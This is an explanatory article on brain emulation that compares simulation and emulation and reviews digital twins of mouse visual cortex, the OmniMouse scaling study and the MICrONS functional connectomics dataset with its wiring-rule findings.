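# Digital twins of neural activity and connectome-based models as a route to brain emulation

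## What brain emulation means and why new brain data revived interest in it

Brain emulation is the attempt to build a computer model that behaves like a brain because it reproduces the brain's components and their interactions at some chosen level of detail. Nobody has yet managed this for any animal, not even a millimetre-long worm with about 300 neurons. For a time, emulation still seemed a serious route to human-level artificial intelligence, because it might be possible to copy a mind without knowing how to design one. Language models then reached that level without copying any brain. Over the same years, neuroscientists learned to record tens of thousands of neurons at once and mapped every connection in a fly's brain, and these data have revived interest in emulation.

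### Emulations, simulations and digital twins

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, though everyday speech uses the words interchangeably. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any method. An emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

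The distinction goes back to Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, who also put it in symbols. Let a brain have a state *x*, a rule *f* that turns the present state and the input *I* into the next state, and a rule *g* that reads off the output *O*:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A model has its own state *X* and its own rules *F* and *G*. It simulates the brain if, starting from a matching state and receiving the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if *F* is the same rule as *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Probably no brain model could pass this test if it were applied strictly, because even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny errors in the starting state grow until the model diverges from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest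 a softer test, in which the model's errors only have to stay below the brain's own noise, since the model then does something the original might equally well have done.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write in the diarist's style and repeat the diarist's opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible answer, whereas an emulation would find the memory trace or report that there is none. The diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain.

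Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of the same report, set a minimum for calling a model an emulation: nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of their synapses, a diversity of cell types, at least a simple spiking unit for each neuron, and a time resolution fine enough to follow individual spikes. A model that meets this minimum is a candidate, and only comparison with the living brain can show whether it is faithful. "Whole brain" is also defined by convention, as 90% of the neurons in the original report and 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume in the web edition.

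In neuroscience, a digital twin is a model fitted to recordings from a particular brain or brain area so that it predicts how those same neurons respond to new input. Building one doesn't require a wiring map. The mouse visual cortex model that Wang and colleagues published in 2025, for instance, was fitted to recorded activity without explicit information about connections. A twin of this kind models the brain in more detail than the diary model does, since it predicts the activity of individual neurons and not just behaviour, but it produces those predictions with a mechanism that engineers designed rather than the one in the mouse's brain.

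Brain-inspired AI resembles the brain even more loosely. An artificial neural network borrows the general idea of many simple units passing weighted signals to each other, but doesn't copy any particular brain. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons, a physician who led the State of Brain Emulation project, notes that these networks have very little in common with actual brain tissue. The vocabulary is unsettled, and Schons uses it inconsistently. The *Guide* calls language models successful brain *simulations*, but in *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons denies that they simulate brains at all, because their architecture is so different. Under the definition above, the *Guide*'s usage is correct, at least for whatever human outputs a language model matches.

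### What neuroscientists can measure

A neuron is a cell that collects signals on branching fibres, the dendrites, and sends its own signal down a single long fibre, the axon. When incoming signals push a typical neuron's voltage past a threshold, it fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs along the axon. A neuron's spikes all look much alike, but their timing and number vary. In the 1920s the physiologist Edgar Adrian found that a stronger stimulus makes a sensory nerve fibre fire more often.

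A synapse is the junction where an axon meets another cell. The spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear with use, and learning depends on this plasticity. Some neurons also pass current directly through tiny channels called gap junctions, and slower chemicals called neuromodulators alter how whole groups of neurons respond. Anyone building a model has to decide how much of this to include.

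An emulation needs three things: recordings of what the neurons do, a map of how they connect, and a model that joins the two.

The main recording method in the cases that matter here is calcium imaging. Researchers engineer an animal's neurons to make a fluorescent protein that brightens when it binds calcium. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, so active cells light up under the microscope. The method can record about a million cells at once in the mouse cortex, but it is slow. One common version of the protein takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half its peak brightness and about 150 to fade by half, and the microscopes typically take between 1 and 30 pictures a second, so a burst of separate spikes blurs into a single signal. Brain tissue also scatters light, which limits the usual microscopes to the top 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres of a mouse's cortex, and researchers usually have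 to clamp the animal's head still.

Implanted electrodes record single spikes with millisecond precision, but only from hundreds or a few thousand neurons near the probe. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole human brain without surgery, but it measures blood oxygen, an indirect sign of activity that takes around ten seconds to rise and fall. Each cubic millimetre of the image averages over tens of thousands of neurons.

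Mapping a brain's wiring requires a dead brain. Ordinary light microscopes cannot resolve the thinnest axons, which are about 50 nanometres wide, so researchers use electron microscopes. They fix the tissue chemically, stain it with heavy metals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and image each slice. Software then aligns the images and traces every neuron from slice to slice. An axon one millimetre long may cross 50,000 images, and one tracing error can split a neuron in two or merge it with its neighbour. People have to find and correct these errors, which Schons estimates takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a complex mouse neuron.

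The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, usually with the number of synapses in each connection. It records one brain at one moment. It also leaves out much of the brain's chemistry, because electron microscopy reveals little about which receptors sit at a synapse or which ion channels a neuron has, and these help determine how strongly one cell affects another.

Zanichelli and colleagues and Schons give roughly these figures for late 2025:

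| Animal | Neurons | Largest share recorded at once, cell by cell | Wiring mapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | about 50% | whole nervous system, several individuals |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | about 80% | whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | about 1% | whole brain, one female and one male |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1–2% | one cubic millimetre, partly corrected |
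| Human | about 86 billion | close to 0% | about one cubic millimetre, mostly uncorrected |

The fly has a finished connectome but very limited recordings of neural activity. Recordings from the fish are rich, but its connectome was still unfinished. Ideally researchers would record an animal's neurons and then map the wiring of those same neurons, a combination known as functional connectomics, but such datasets are rare and expensive. The mismatch between wiring and activity data will probably get worse in mammals, because researchers can image a dead brain for years, while a living brain moves and scatters light, which makes its activity harder to record.

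In the model, the connectome fixes which neurons can signal to which, and the recordings help set everything else, such as how quickly a neuron recovers after a spike or how strong a given synapse is. Values that nobody has measured, and that must be assumed or fitted, are called free parameters. A single detailed neuron model can easily have 50,000 of them. More recording does not necessarily determine their values. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that different circuits can produce identical activity, so a model may fit everything researchers have observed and still have the wrong internal workings. Researchers can check for this by switching chosen neurons on or off, commonly with light-sensitive proteins (optogenetics), and seeing whether the model reacts as the animal does. Of all the tests of an emulation, this one bears most directly on the definition because it probes cause and effect.

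### The 2008 roadmap and the road AI took

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, after a two-day workshop there in May 2007 with experts in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. Their plan was to scan a brain in fine slices, translate the images into a software model, and run the model with a simulated body in a simulated environment. Researchers would begin with something like the worm, then move on to an insect or a snail, a mouse, a larger mammal and finally a human. They could test for memory by training an animal before the scan and checking whether the emulation still showed the trained response.

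Brain emulation was a candidate for the first human-level AI because it seemed to require so little theory. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesised that intelligence would emerge from a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change, even if nobody understood that intelligence or why the cortex is organised as it is. They contrasted this with AI research, which in 2008 had no clear measure of its distance from success. Emulation, by comparison, looked like a problem of building better microscopes and bigger computers.

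The hypothesis depends heavily on scale separation, which means that a model can leave out details below some level without changing the result. A programmer who emulates an old computer can ignore the currents in its chips, because only the logical operations matter to the result. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation because small eddies keep changing the large ones, and if brains are similar, emulation is probably hopeless. The question is still open, but in an informal poll at the workshop, most participants put the likely level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track chemical concentrations in parts of each cell. A few thought that less or more detail would be needed.

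Sandberg and Bostrom also named AI as a technology that might overtake emulation, and it did. A language model starts with random connection weights, predicts the next word in a text, and adjusts the weights when the prediction is wrong. Repeating this over much of the internet has produced systems that surpass people at many cognitive tasks. Schons compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping. The roadmap was right that intelligence could be produced without a theory of intelligence, but these systems learned from text, which was abundant and already on computers. Brain data, by contrast, come from a few thousand laboratories, and making a wiring map requires killing the animal.

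### Why the idea came back

Sceptics have a strong case from history. The worm's wiring diagram appeared in 1986, and there is still no convincing digital worm. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain and produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals proved harder than expected. Schons replies that the problem was a lack of measurements. A single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons, more than enough for a worm, but nobody had the recordings to set the parameters. This seems right, but it also means that a connectome alone was never going to be enough.

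Recording neural activity has become faster and reconstructing neurons less expensive since the roadmap. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data rate of neural recordings, which combines the number of neurons and the sampling speed, has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. Reconstructing one neuron cost around $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Schons found brain emulation absurd in 2023 but now thinks a human emulation is plausible within decades.

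Much depends on what exactly a given project has copied, and there are three levels to keep apart:

- **Wiring.** The model takes its connections from a measured connectome, while other properties are assumed or learned. Such a connectome-constrained model may have the right anatomy and the wrong dynamics.
- **Activity.** The model predicts what recorded neurons do, as a digital twin does, possibly through connections that no brain contains.
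- **Behaviour.** The model reproduces what an animal does or what a person says or chooses. For people this often goes by the name of behavioural emulation, although by the definition above it is simulation, and the diary model is an example.

Success at one level does not guarantee success at another, and an emulation would need a single model that succeeds at all three for the right causal reasons.

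The new data raise the questions of whether they reopen the route to emulation or only yield better models of parts of brains, and whether neural data could help shape AI before any emulation exists. Zanichelli and colleagues report a hope that AI with an architecture closer to the brain's might be easier to align with human values, so that it acts as people want. Schons came to the field hoping to make AI models safer by passing human thought and behaviour directly into them, but has grown less certain of this because AI is moving so fast.

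## A trained model of the mouse visual cortex

Digital twins simulate neural activity, and a model of the mouse visual cortex shows how far researchers can get with this approach without a wiring map. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial neural network to predict how thousands of neurons in a mouse's brain respond to video on a screen in front of it. The network is a foundation model, meaning that researchers train it once on a large pooled dataset and then adapt it to new subjects or tasks with little extra data. Once adapted to a particular mouse, it serves as that mouse's twin.

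### The recordings

The team recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice. Each mouse was awake and free to walk on a treadmill, with its head clamped, while film clips played on a monitor 15 centimetres from its left eye. The researchers chose films with a lot of action, such as *Mad Max*, because mice see mainly movement and little detail or colour (Bai, 2025, *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research*).

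The recordings used calcium imaging and covered only excitatory neurons, which make their targets more likely to fire. These neurons lay in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, and in the higher visual areas around it. A camera tracked the mouse's pupil, and a sensor measured the animal's walking speed. The microscope measured each neuron only six or seven times a second, and the team interpolated these measurements to about 30 values a second to match the video's frame rate. The model therefore learned to predict a fairly smooth curve of activity rather than single spikes.

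A recording session lasts about an hour before the mouse loses interest or the equipment drifts, which yields very little data for a large network. Wang and colleagues therefore pooled more than 900 minutes of responses from about 66,000 neurons in eight of the mice and trained one shared network on the combined data.

### From a video frame to a neuron's response

The network has four modules: perspective, modulation, core and readout. Suppose a single frame appears on the monitor for a thirtieth of a second.

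The perspective module computes how each frame on the monitor fell on the mouse's retina, given where the mouse was looking. A small network uses the position of the pupil to estimate how far the eye has rotated. The module then represents the retina as a grid of points on a sphere, traces a line from each point to the monitor, and takes the brightness of the pixels where the line lands.

The modulation module accounts for the animal's state, because the same picture evokes different responses in a running mouse and a drowsy one. It is a small recurrent network that takes in walking speed, pupil size and the rate at which pupil size is changing, and outputs eight numbers. Because the network is recurrent, its output also depends on its own earlier states.

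Most of the computation happens in the core. Its first stage uses convolutions, small filters that slide across the image and respond to local patterns such as edges. The filters also cover several earlier frames, so they can respond to movement. The second stage is recurrent, combining the filtered image with the eight modulation numbers and its own state from the previous frame. The core outputs 512 feature maps, each giving the strength of one learned visual feature at every place in the image.

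Individual neurons appear only in the readout. For each recorded neuron, this module stores a position in the visual field, 512 weights *w* and an offset *b*. It looks up the 512 feature values *h* at that position and computes the predicted response *r*:

*r* = exp(*h* · *w* + *b*)

The position represents the neuron's receptive field, the part of the visual field it responds to, and the exponential keeps the prediction above zero.

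Training adjusts all four modules to reduce the sum of *r* − *y* log *r* over all neurons and moments, where *r* is the predicted response and *y* is the recorded one. This formula suits counts of events such as spikes, because it tolerates larger errors where the expected count is larger. It outperformed squared error by 9.6%. Removing the perspective module lowered accuracy by only 2.3%, and removing the modulation module by 2.8%, so most of the predictive power must come from the picture on the screen rather than from eye tracking or the animal's alertness.

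For a new mouse, the researchers keep the core's parameters fixed and fit new perspective, modulation and readout modules to recordings from that animal. Each neuron needs 515 numbers (two for position, 512 weights and the offset), or about 4.6 million for a mouse with 8,862 recorded neurons. The model doesn't have to relearn how to turn video into useful features. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* explains that this kind of transfer works because patterns of collective activity recur across animals, and researchers can recover them from different samples of neurons. Because the twins of different mice share the same core, each twin is only partly specific to its animal.

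### Scoring a prediction against a noisy neuron

A neuron never responds in exactly the same way twice, even to an identical clip. A perfect model of its typical response would therefore still disagree with any recording, and a raw correlation between prediction and recording would make the model look worse than it is. Normalized correlation corrects for this. Researchers show the same clip *N* times, average the neuron's responses, and compute the correlation *C* between this average and the prediction. They then divide *C* by an estimate of the highest correlation that a perfect model could reach:

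normalized correlation = *C* / *C*ₘₐₓ,  where *C*ₘₐₓ = √[ (*N* × *A* − *B*) / ((*N* − 1) × *A*) ]

Here *A* is the variance over time of the averaged response, and *B* is the variance over time of the response in a single showing, averaged over the showings. The formula works because averaging over *N* showings divides the noise variance by *N* and leaves the repeatable signal unchanged. If the signal has variance *S*, the numerator equals (*N* − 1) × *S* and the expression reduces to √(*S*/*A*), so the ceiling depends on the share of the averaged response's variance that is signal.

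Suppose a mouse sees a clip 10 times and, for one neuron, *A* is 1 and *B* is 4.24. Then *C*ₘₐₓ = √[(10 − 4.24)/9] = √0.64 = 0.8. If the prediction correlates with the averaged response at 0.56, the normalized correlation is 0.56/0.8 = 0.70. Squaring this gives 0.49, so the model accounts for about half of the repeatable variation in the neuron's response. A normalized correlation of 0.65 corresponds to about 42%.

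The correction treats all variation between showings of the same video as noise. Some of it is noise in the microscope or the cell, but some comes from the brain doing other things, such as shifting its attention. A twin can therefore score perfectly on this measure and still fail to predict activity that the video doesn't drive.

### How accurate the predictions are

In 2018, Sinz and colleagues published the most accurate earlier model of how the mouse visual cortex responds to video. When both models were trained and tested on the same recordings from three mice, Wang and colleagues' network scored 25 to 46% higher, so the gain must come from its design and training.

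To test what the shared core adds, the team fitted two kinds of model to each of four mice whose data had not been used to train it. One kind used the frozen core, and the other was trained from scratch on that mouse's data alone. The team repeated this with 4 to 76 minutes of natural video. The models trained from scratch needed more than 60 minutes to pass a median normalized correlation of 0.65 in every mouse, while those with the frozen core needed less than 30.

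They also tested the models on kinds of image that had never appeared in training: still photographs, flashing dots, drifting noise, clouds of moving dots, and drifting Gabor filters, which are small blurred patches of stripes. The frozen core helped with all of them. For the Gabor filters, models with the core passed 0.55 after fitting to only 16 minutes of natural video, whereas models trained from scratch needed over an hour.

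The advantage is greatest when researchers can't collect more data. In the MICrONS project, a team recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one mouse over 14 sessions, then sliced the tissue to map its wiring. Each session provided an average of 42 minutes of training video. Models trained on a single session scored between 0.48 and 0.65 on new videos, and the frozen core raised this to between 0.58 and 0.76. Wang and colleagues have publicly released the mouse's digital twin, with instructions for fitting the core to new animals. The readout weights also carry some information about a neuron's anatomy and connections, which researchers could check against the MICrONS map.

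The mouse twins' success on new types of stimulus is informative because models of visual neurons have often done badly outside their training material. Madan, Xiao and Cao (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, recorded from the visual cortex of seven macaques as they looked at 8,233 photographs. When the test photographs differed systematically from the training ones, the models retained as little as 20% of their usual accuracy. The comparison with the mouse twins is loose, because the animals and the models were different. Still, a network that had learned only the statistics of films should also have failed on clouds of dots. The mouse twins did not, so their core probably contains something closer to a general rule for how the mouse visual areas turn images into responses.

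The new stimuli were only new in a limited sense, though. Edges, stripes and moving textures occur throughout natural films, so the artificial patterns may have resembled parts of the training data. In every test, the mouse was also clamped in front of a monitor with no task to perform.

### Experiments on the model

An accurate twin allows experiments *in silico*, on the model instead of the animal. To check that such experiments give the right answers, Wang and colleagues repeated a classic one. Many neurons in V1 respond best to edges at a particular angle. The team measured the preferred angles of about 30,000 neurons in three living mice and then in the twins, which had been trained only on natural video. Among the 11% of neurons with the strongest preference in the twins, the two measurements differed by a median of 4 degrees. With a looser threshold that included 43% of the neurons,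 the difference was 7 degrees. Receptive field locations estimated from the twins were also accurate to within about 2 degrees of visual angle, again for strongly tuned neurons.

A harder test is to use a twin to discover something and then check it in the living neurons. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, did this with a smaller network for still images. On the first day they showed mice 5,100 photographs and recorded the responses. Overnight they trained the network and used it to design images for particular neurons. For each neuron, they first searched for the image that would excite it most. They then searched for 20 more images, as different from one another as possible, that should each still produce at least 85% of that maximum response. The next day they showed these images to the same neurons.

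In 500 neurons from eight mice, the designed images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, compared with a predicted 85%. Control images that differed from the best image by the same amount, but in random ways, produced much weaker responses. The designed images also revealed a type of neuron that nobody had described. One part of its receptive field requires a fixed pattern, while the other responds to almost any sample of a certain texture. Ding and colleagues suggest that such neurons help to detect the edges of objects. Researchers would have struggled to find this by showing photographs, because the model predicted that only 0.006% of 41 million natural image fragments would excite the neurons enough.

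I find this kind of evidence more persuasive than a good score on held-out images.

Searching for the image that a model predicts will most excite a neuron tends to exploit the model's errors, so images designed with a faulty model would have failed to excite the real neuron.

Twins also let researchers combine data from animals that they could never record together. *Decoding spatial and semantic information from large-scale visual cortical activity* (2026) used several twins to predict how 116,705 neurons from separate recordings would respond to the same films. It added these predictions to the training data for a program that reconstructs films from brain activity, but tested the program only on measured responses. This was necessary because the virtual population's responses were predicted, not recorded simultaneously.

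### Inside the network

The network could produce all of these results without working the way the cortex does. Its core is a generic design developed for other purposes, and the recurrent stage adapts a network first published for forecasting rain. The core's internal units do not correspond to neurons. The recorded neurons are represented only at the output, and the predicted activity of one never feeds into another. If a researcher switched off one neuron in the twin, the predicted activity of the others would not change, whereas in a mouse the neurons downstream could respond differently. Researchers therefore can't test this model by switching neurons on and off, as they would test an emulation.

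In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) presented drifting stripes and flowing patterns to the released network and compared its internal units with recordings from the mouse retina and V1. The recurrent stage resembled V1 most closely, with an average similarity of 0.53 on four standard measures, against 0.29 for the first layer. Other stages showed large differences. The early layers contained a group of units that stayed active whatever the pattern, unlike anything in the retina. The readout's features fell into separate clusters, while the responses of real V1 neurons form a continuum. Even at the output, many simulated neurons gave brief bursts of activity that did not match the V1 recordings. Bertram and colleagues call the model only a "partial digital twin".

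Accurate prediction of neural activity seems to narrow down what a network represents without fully determining it, and it constrains the circuit that does the computation even less. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained eight networks with different visual front ends on the same recordings from three freely moving mice. The networks that predicted the neurons better also tended to carry more usable information about the angle and contrast of a pattern. But two networks with almost the same prediction score, 0.527 and 0.533, had quite different internal activity. A simple classifier used that activity to identify which of eight angles a set of stripes had, and it was right 78% of the time with one network and 61% with the other.

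The twin also models only a small part of the mouse. In the four test animals it covered between 8,000 and about 10,000 neurons, out of roughly 70 million in the brain, and even the twin of the MICrONS mouse covers only about 0.1%, all within one sensory system. The model takes in walking speed and pupil size but doesn't output behaviour, so it cannot act. Its parameters stay fixed after training, so it has no plasticity, and its only memory is the passing state of its recurrent stages. Adding a body might be difficult. The essay in The Transmitter points out that the path from sensation to movement depends on attention, the state of the body and perhaps a lifetime of experience, and suggests that learning all of this from recordings may be intractable.

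### More data or more parameters

Language models improved greatly as companies made them larger and trained them on more text. In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) tested whether brain models would too, using recordings they had made of 3.1 million neurons in the visual cortex of 73 mice over 323 sessions. OmniMouse is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and it handles short stretches of a neuron's activity much as a language model handles pieces of words. During training, the researchers hide part of the data and the network has to fill it in. Because they vary which part they hide, the same network learns to predict neurons' activity from video, infer some neurons' activity from that of others, forecast the next second of activity from the previous one, and estimate walking speed and pupil size from neural activity.

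Forecasting is the most interesting of these tasks for emulation because it predicts a later state of a population of neurons from the present one. Sandberg and Bostrom's rule *f* does the same, although OmniMouse doesn't model synapses. Forecasting can also capture some of the variation between showings that normalized correlation discards.

The scores are raw correlations with responses to single showings, so they look much lower than the earlier model's scores and can't be compared with them. For the example neuron above, even a perfect model of the response to the video would reach only about 0.39 on this measure. The table gives some results for networks of different sizes.

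| Shared parameters | Sessions used in training | Forecast from past activity | Forecast from past activity and video | Estimate of behaviour from activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 8 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 5 million | 323 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| 80 million | 323 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| 300 million | 323 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.76 |

Training on forty times as many sessions raised the score for forecasts with video from 0.25 to 0.32. Making the network sixty times larger then raised it only to 0.34, with little gain beyond 80 million parameters. Larger networks made better use of extra data, but they needed a minimum amount before they outperformed smaller ones. Willeke and colleagues conclude that models of the mouse visual cortex are limited by data rather than parameters, the reverse of the usual situation in language and computer vision. In a macaque study covered by Neuroscience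 News in *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain*, Cowley and colleagues similarly question whether models of the visual cortex need millions of parameters.

The parameter counts in the table exclude the 128 numbers that OmniMouse learns to identify each neuron, which total about 400 million for 3.1 million neurons. This part of the model grows with every new recording, and Willeke and colleagues list it among the obstacles to scaling further.

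It's less clear what kind of data would help most. Forty times as many sessions brought steady but modest gains, and the team suspects that the films and images were too uniform. They call for richer tasks and more varied stimuli as well as larger recordings. They also suggest that brain models might suddenly gain new abilities at some scale, as language models have seemed to do. So far this is only an analogy, since the curves they report rise smoothly.

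OmniMouse came out of Stanford's Enigma Project, co-founded by Andreas Tolias, the senior researcher behind both mouse models. Enigma aims to build a foundation model of the mouse and primate brain, according to Stanford's *Marlowe Computing Spotlight*, and has used more than 200 billion data points and 128 high-end graphics processors to train networks with billions of parameters. Another goal, according to the Simons Foundation's *Andreas Tolias*, is to use what the recordings reveal to design AI that is more efficient and easier to interpret. The Stanford Digital Brain Project, described in The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), is a separate effort that plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years.

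In OmniMouse, increasing model size stopped helping at 80 million parameters, so Enigma's enormous networks make sense only if the recordings grow too, which the project is working on. In *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault describes Enigma as building the largest functional atlas ever collected, using a new generation of electrode probes that quadrupled recording throughput. Electrodes would also record the timing of single spikes, but not the connections between neurons.

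## Wiring and activity from one cubic millimetre of mouse brain

The mouse twins predict activity without using wiring data. To find out how wiring and activity are related, researchers need to measure both in the same neurons. The largest such dataset comes from the MICrONS project (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks). In 1979 the biologist Francis Crick gave the wiring and activity of a cubic millimetre of brain as an example of an impossible request. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) present the dataset as a first draft of what Crick described.

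### From a living mouse to a wiring map

The team operated on 31 mice and chose one, a male about eleven weeks old. Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine imaged its neurons in 14 sessions over roughly a week in March 2018. In each session, they showed the mouse about 84 minutes of video, mostly ten-second clips from films, sports footage and a computer-rendered environment. They showed six of the clips ten times per session to measure how reliably each neuron responded.

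The microscope covered only a few depths at a time, so the researchers moved it between sessions until they had recorded an estimated 75,909 excitatory neurons in V1 and three neighbouring areas. Inhibitory neurons, which make their targets less likely to fire, did not carry the fluorescent protein, so their activity was not recorded.

Baylor then shipped the mouse to the Allen Institute, where researchers removed the tissue, stained it and cut it into 27,972 slices about 40 nanometres thick. The cutting took 12 days, and people watched the machine in shifts around the clock because losing several slices in a row would have broken every axon that crossed the gap. Five electron microscopes imaged the slices for about six months and produced two petabytes (two million gigabytes) of data.

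Software at Princeton University aligned the images, traced the cells and marked the synapses. To check the synapse detection, the team marked 8,611 synapses by hand in small samples of the volume. About 96% of the software's detections were real, and it found 89% of the synapses the team had marked.

People then corrected the tracing, a job known as proofreading. By September 2024 the dataset contained more than a million corrections, some made by other software.

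Finally, the team had to match the recorded neurons to the traced ones. Experts marked about 2,900 landmarks visible in both sets of images, mainly cell bodies and branching blood vessels. Software used these to align the two volumes, with an average error of 3.8 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). The experts then matched 15,439 neurons by hand. An automatic method has matched 29,620 and agrees with the experts in 89% of cases.

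### How much of the map is finished

| MICrONS dataset | Count |
|---|---|
| Cells of all kinds | more than 200,000 |
| Synapses detected by software | 524 million |
| Neurons traced as separate cells | 84,035 |
| Excitatory neurons with recorded activity | about 75,909 |
| Recorded neurons matched to traced ones by hand | 15,439 |
| Neurons with proofread axons | 1,433 |

Proofreaders have corrected the axons of only 1.7% of the separately traced neurons, and some of those axons are still incomplete. A knife change partway through cutting divided the tissue into two parts, and Bae and colleagues report proofreading only in the larger one, which has about 65% of the slices and contains 337 million synapses. Proofread neurons make a little over 900,000 connections onto other identified neurons, or about 0.3% of the synapses in that part.

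Proofreading is slow because a long axon needs between 100 and 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week. At those rates, correcting the remaining axons by hand would take between 300 and 4,000 person-years. The team hopes to use the million existing corrections to train better software.

The software reconstructs dendrites much more accurately than axons. When it assigns an incoming synapse to a neuron, it picks the right neuron 99% of the time, so researchers can correct one axon and then identify most of its targets. One neuron in V1, for instance, makes 1,412 synapses within the volume. Of these, 1,053 lead to a cell that the software could identify and 359 to detached fragments. For 365 of the synapses, researchers know how the receiving neuron responded to video.

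### Which neurons connect

Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used the map to test whether neurons with similar responses tend to connect. Earlier studies had found this "like-to-like" pattern in small pieces of V1, usually within a single cortical layer. The team identified 4,811 recorded neurons that received synapses from 148 neurons with proofread axons.

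Neurons with similar preferences may sit near each other, so an axon might reach them more often just because of where it runs. To control for this, the team compared each neuron's targets with two other groups. Neurons in the first group, the near misses, had a dendrite within 5 micrometres of the axon but received no synapse from it. Neurons in the second group were in the same region, but the axon never came near their dendrites. If position alone explained the wiring, the targets' preferences should be no more similar to the neuron's own than those of the near misses.

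To measure how similarly neurons responded, the team ran 250 new video clips through the mouse's digital twin and correlated the predicted responses of each pair. They used predictions because only six clips in the real recordings had enough repeats to average out the noise. In tests on three other mice, digital-twin estimates were closer to a benchmark based on 30 repeated clips than direct measurements from six clips were. The main results also held when the team used the real recordings.

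Neurons were most similar to the neurons their axons connected to, less similar to those their axons passed near without connecting, and least similar to those their axons never approached. This was true within V1, within the higher visual areas, and for connections in either direction between them. Axons therefore tend to run near the dendrites of similar neurons and, among the neurons they pass, to connect to the more similar ones.

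To isolate this second preference, Ding and colleagues counted synapses per millimetre of shared path, meaning the length of dendrite that lies within 5 micrometres of the axon. Within V1 the average was 1.12, so most encounters, which are far shorter than a millimetre, produce no synapse. They then fitted a model of this form:

log(synapses per millimetre) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × similarity + adjustments

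The adjustments account for the areas involved and for differences between the sending neurons. A positive *β*₁ means that similar neurons form more synapses over the same length of shared path.

The twin also let the team separate two kinds of similarity, because it stores where in the visual field a neuron responds separately from the 512 weights that describe which features it responds to. Both kinds of similarity predicted how far an axon and a dendrite ran together. Once the two were close, only similar features predicted more synapses. Nearby receptive fields made no difference or, in V1, went with fewer synapses. Among the 6,608 connected pairs, those with several synapses or larger ones also had more similar features, but their receptive fields were no closer.

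These effects are small, but the large sample makes them detectable. The team reports a correlation of 0.032 between the size of a synapse and the similarity of the two neurons' responses, which would explain 0.1% of the variation. The p-value reported for the same pairs is far too small for that correlation. It would fit a correlation of about 0.12, which would still explain little more than 1% of the variation.

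A 2026 re-test gives a similar impression. Zhiwei Ding (not the Ding who led the 2025 study) and colleagues, whose designed images revealed the two-part receptive fields, compared the images that the model predicted would most excite each neuron. The average similarity was 0.06 for connected pairs and 0.03 for near misses. There were 706 connected pairs and 18,162 near misses, so fewer than 4% of the pairs that came close were connected. Because so few were connected and the difference in similarity was so small, the best guess for any particular pair would almost always be that it isn't connected, however similar the two neurons are.

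The rule also has an exception within the upper layers of V1, where earlier studies had found that it held. Connected neurons there preferred edges at similar angles, but so did neurons that came close to each other without connecting. The 2025 team attributes this to the sample's location, in a part of V1 where the neurons share a bias towards certain angles.

To see whether like-to-like wiring could be useful, the same team trained an artificial recurrent network with 1,000 units to recognise handwritten digits. Training made similar units more likely to connect. Removing like-to-like connections reduced the network's accuracy more than removing random connections of the same strength. This result makes it more plausible that like-to-like wiring is useful in the mouse, but the experiment showed a benefit only in the artificial network.

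### The functional barcode

Wang and colleagues call a neuron's 512 weights its functional barcode, because they summarise which visual features drive the neuron and how strongly. The weights apply to features that the twin's shared core has learned, so a barcode describes a neuron within one fitted model and is not a direct measurement. The barcodes contain anatomical information even though the twin's training used no anatomical data.

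A simple classifier used the barcodes to identify which of four visual areas a neuron belonged to. Averaged across the areas, it was right 68% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For 11 types of excitatory cell, which anatomists distinguish by shape, it was right only 32% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. The cell types lie at different depths and deeper neurons give noisier recordings, so the classifier might only have learned to recognise noise. But Wang and colleagues found that depth and barcode together predicted cell type significantly better than depth alone.

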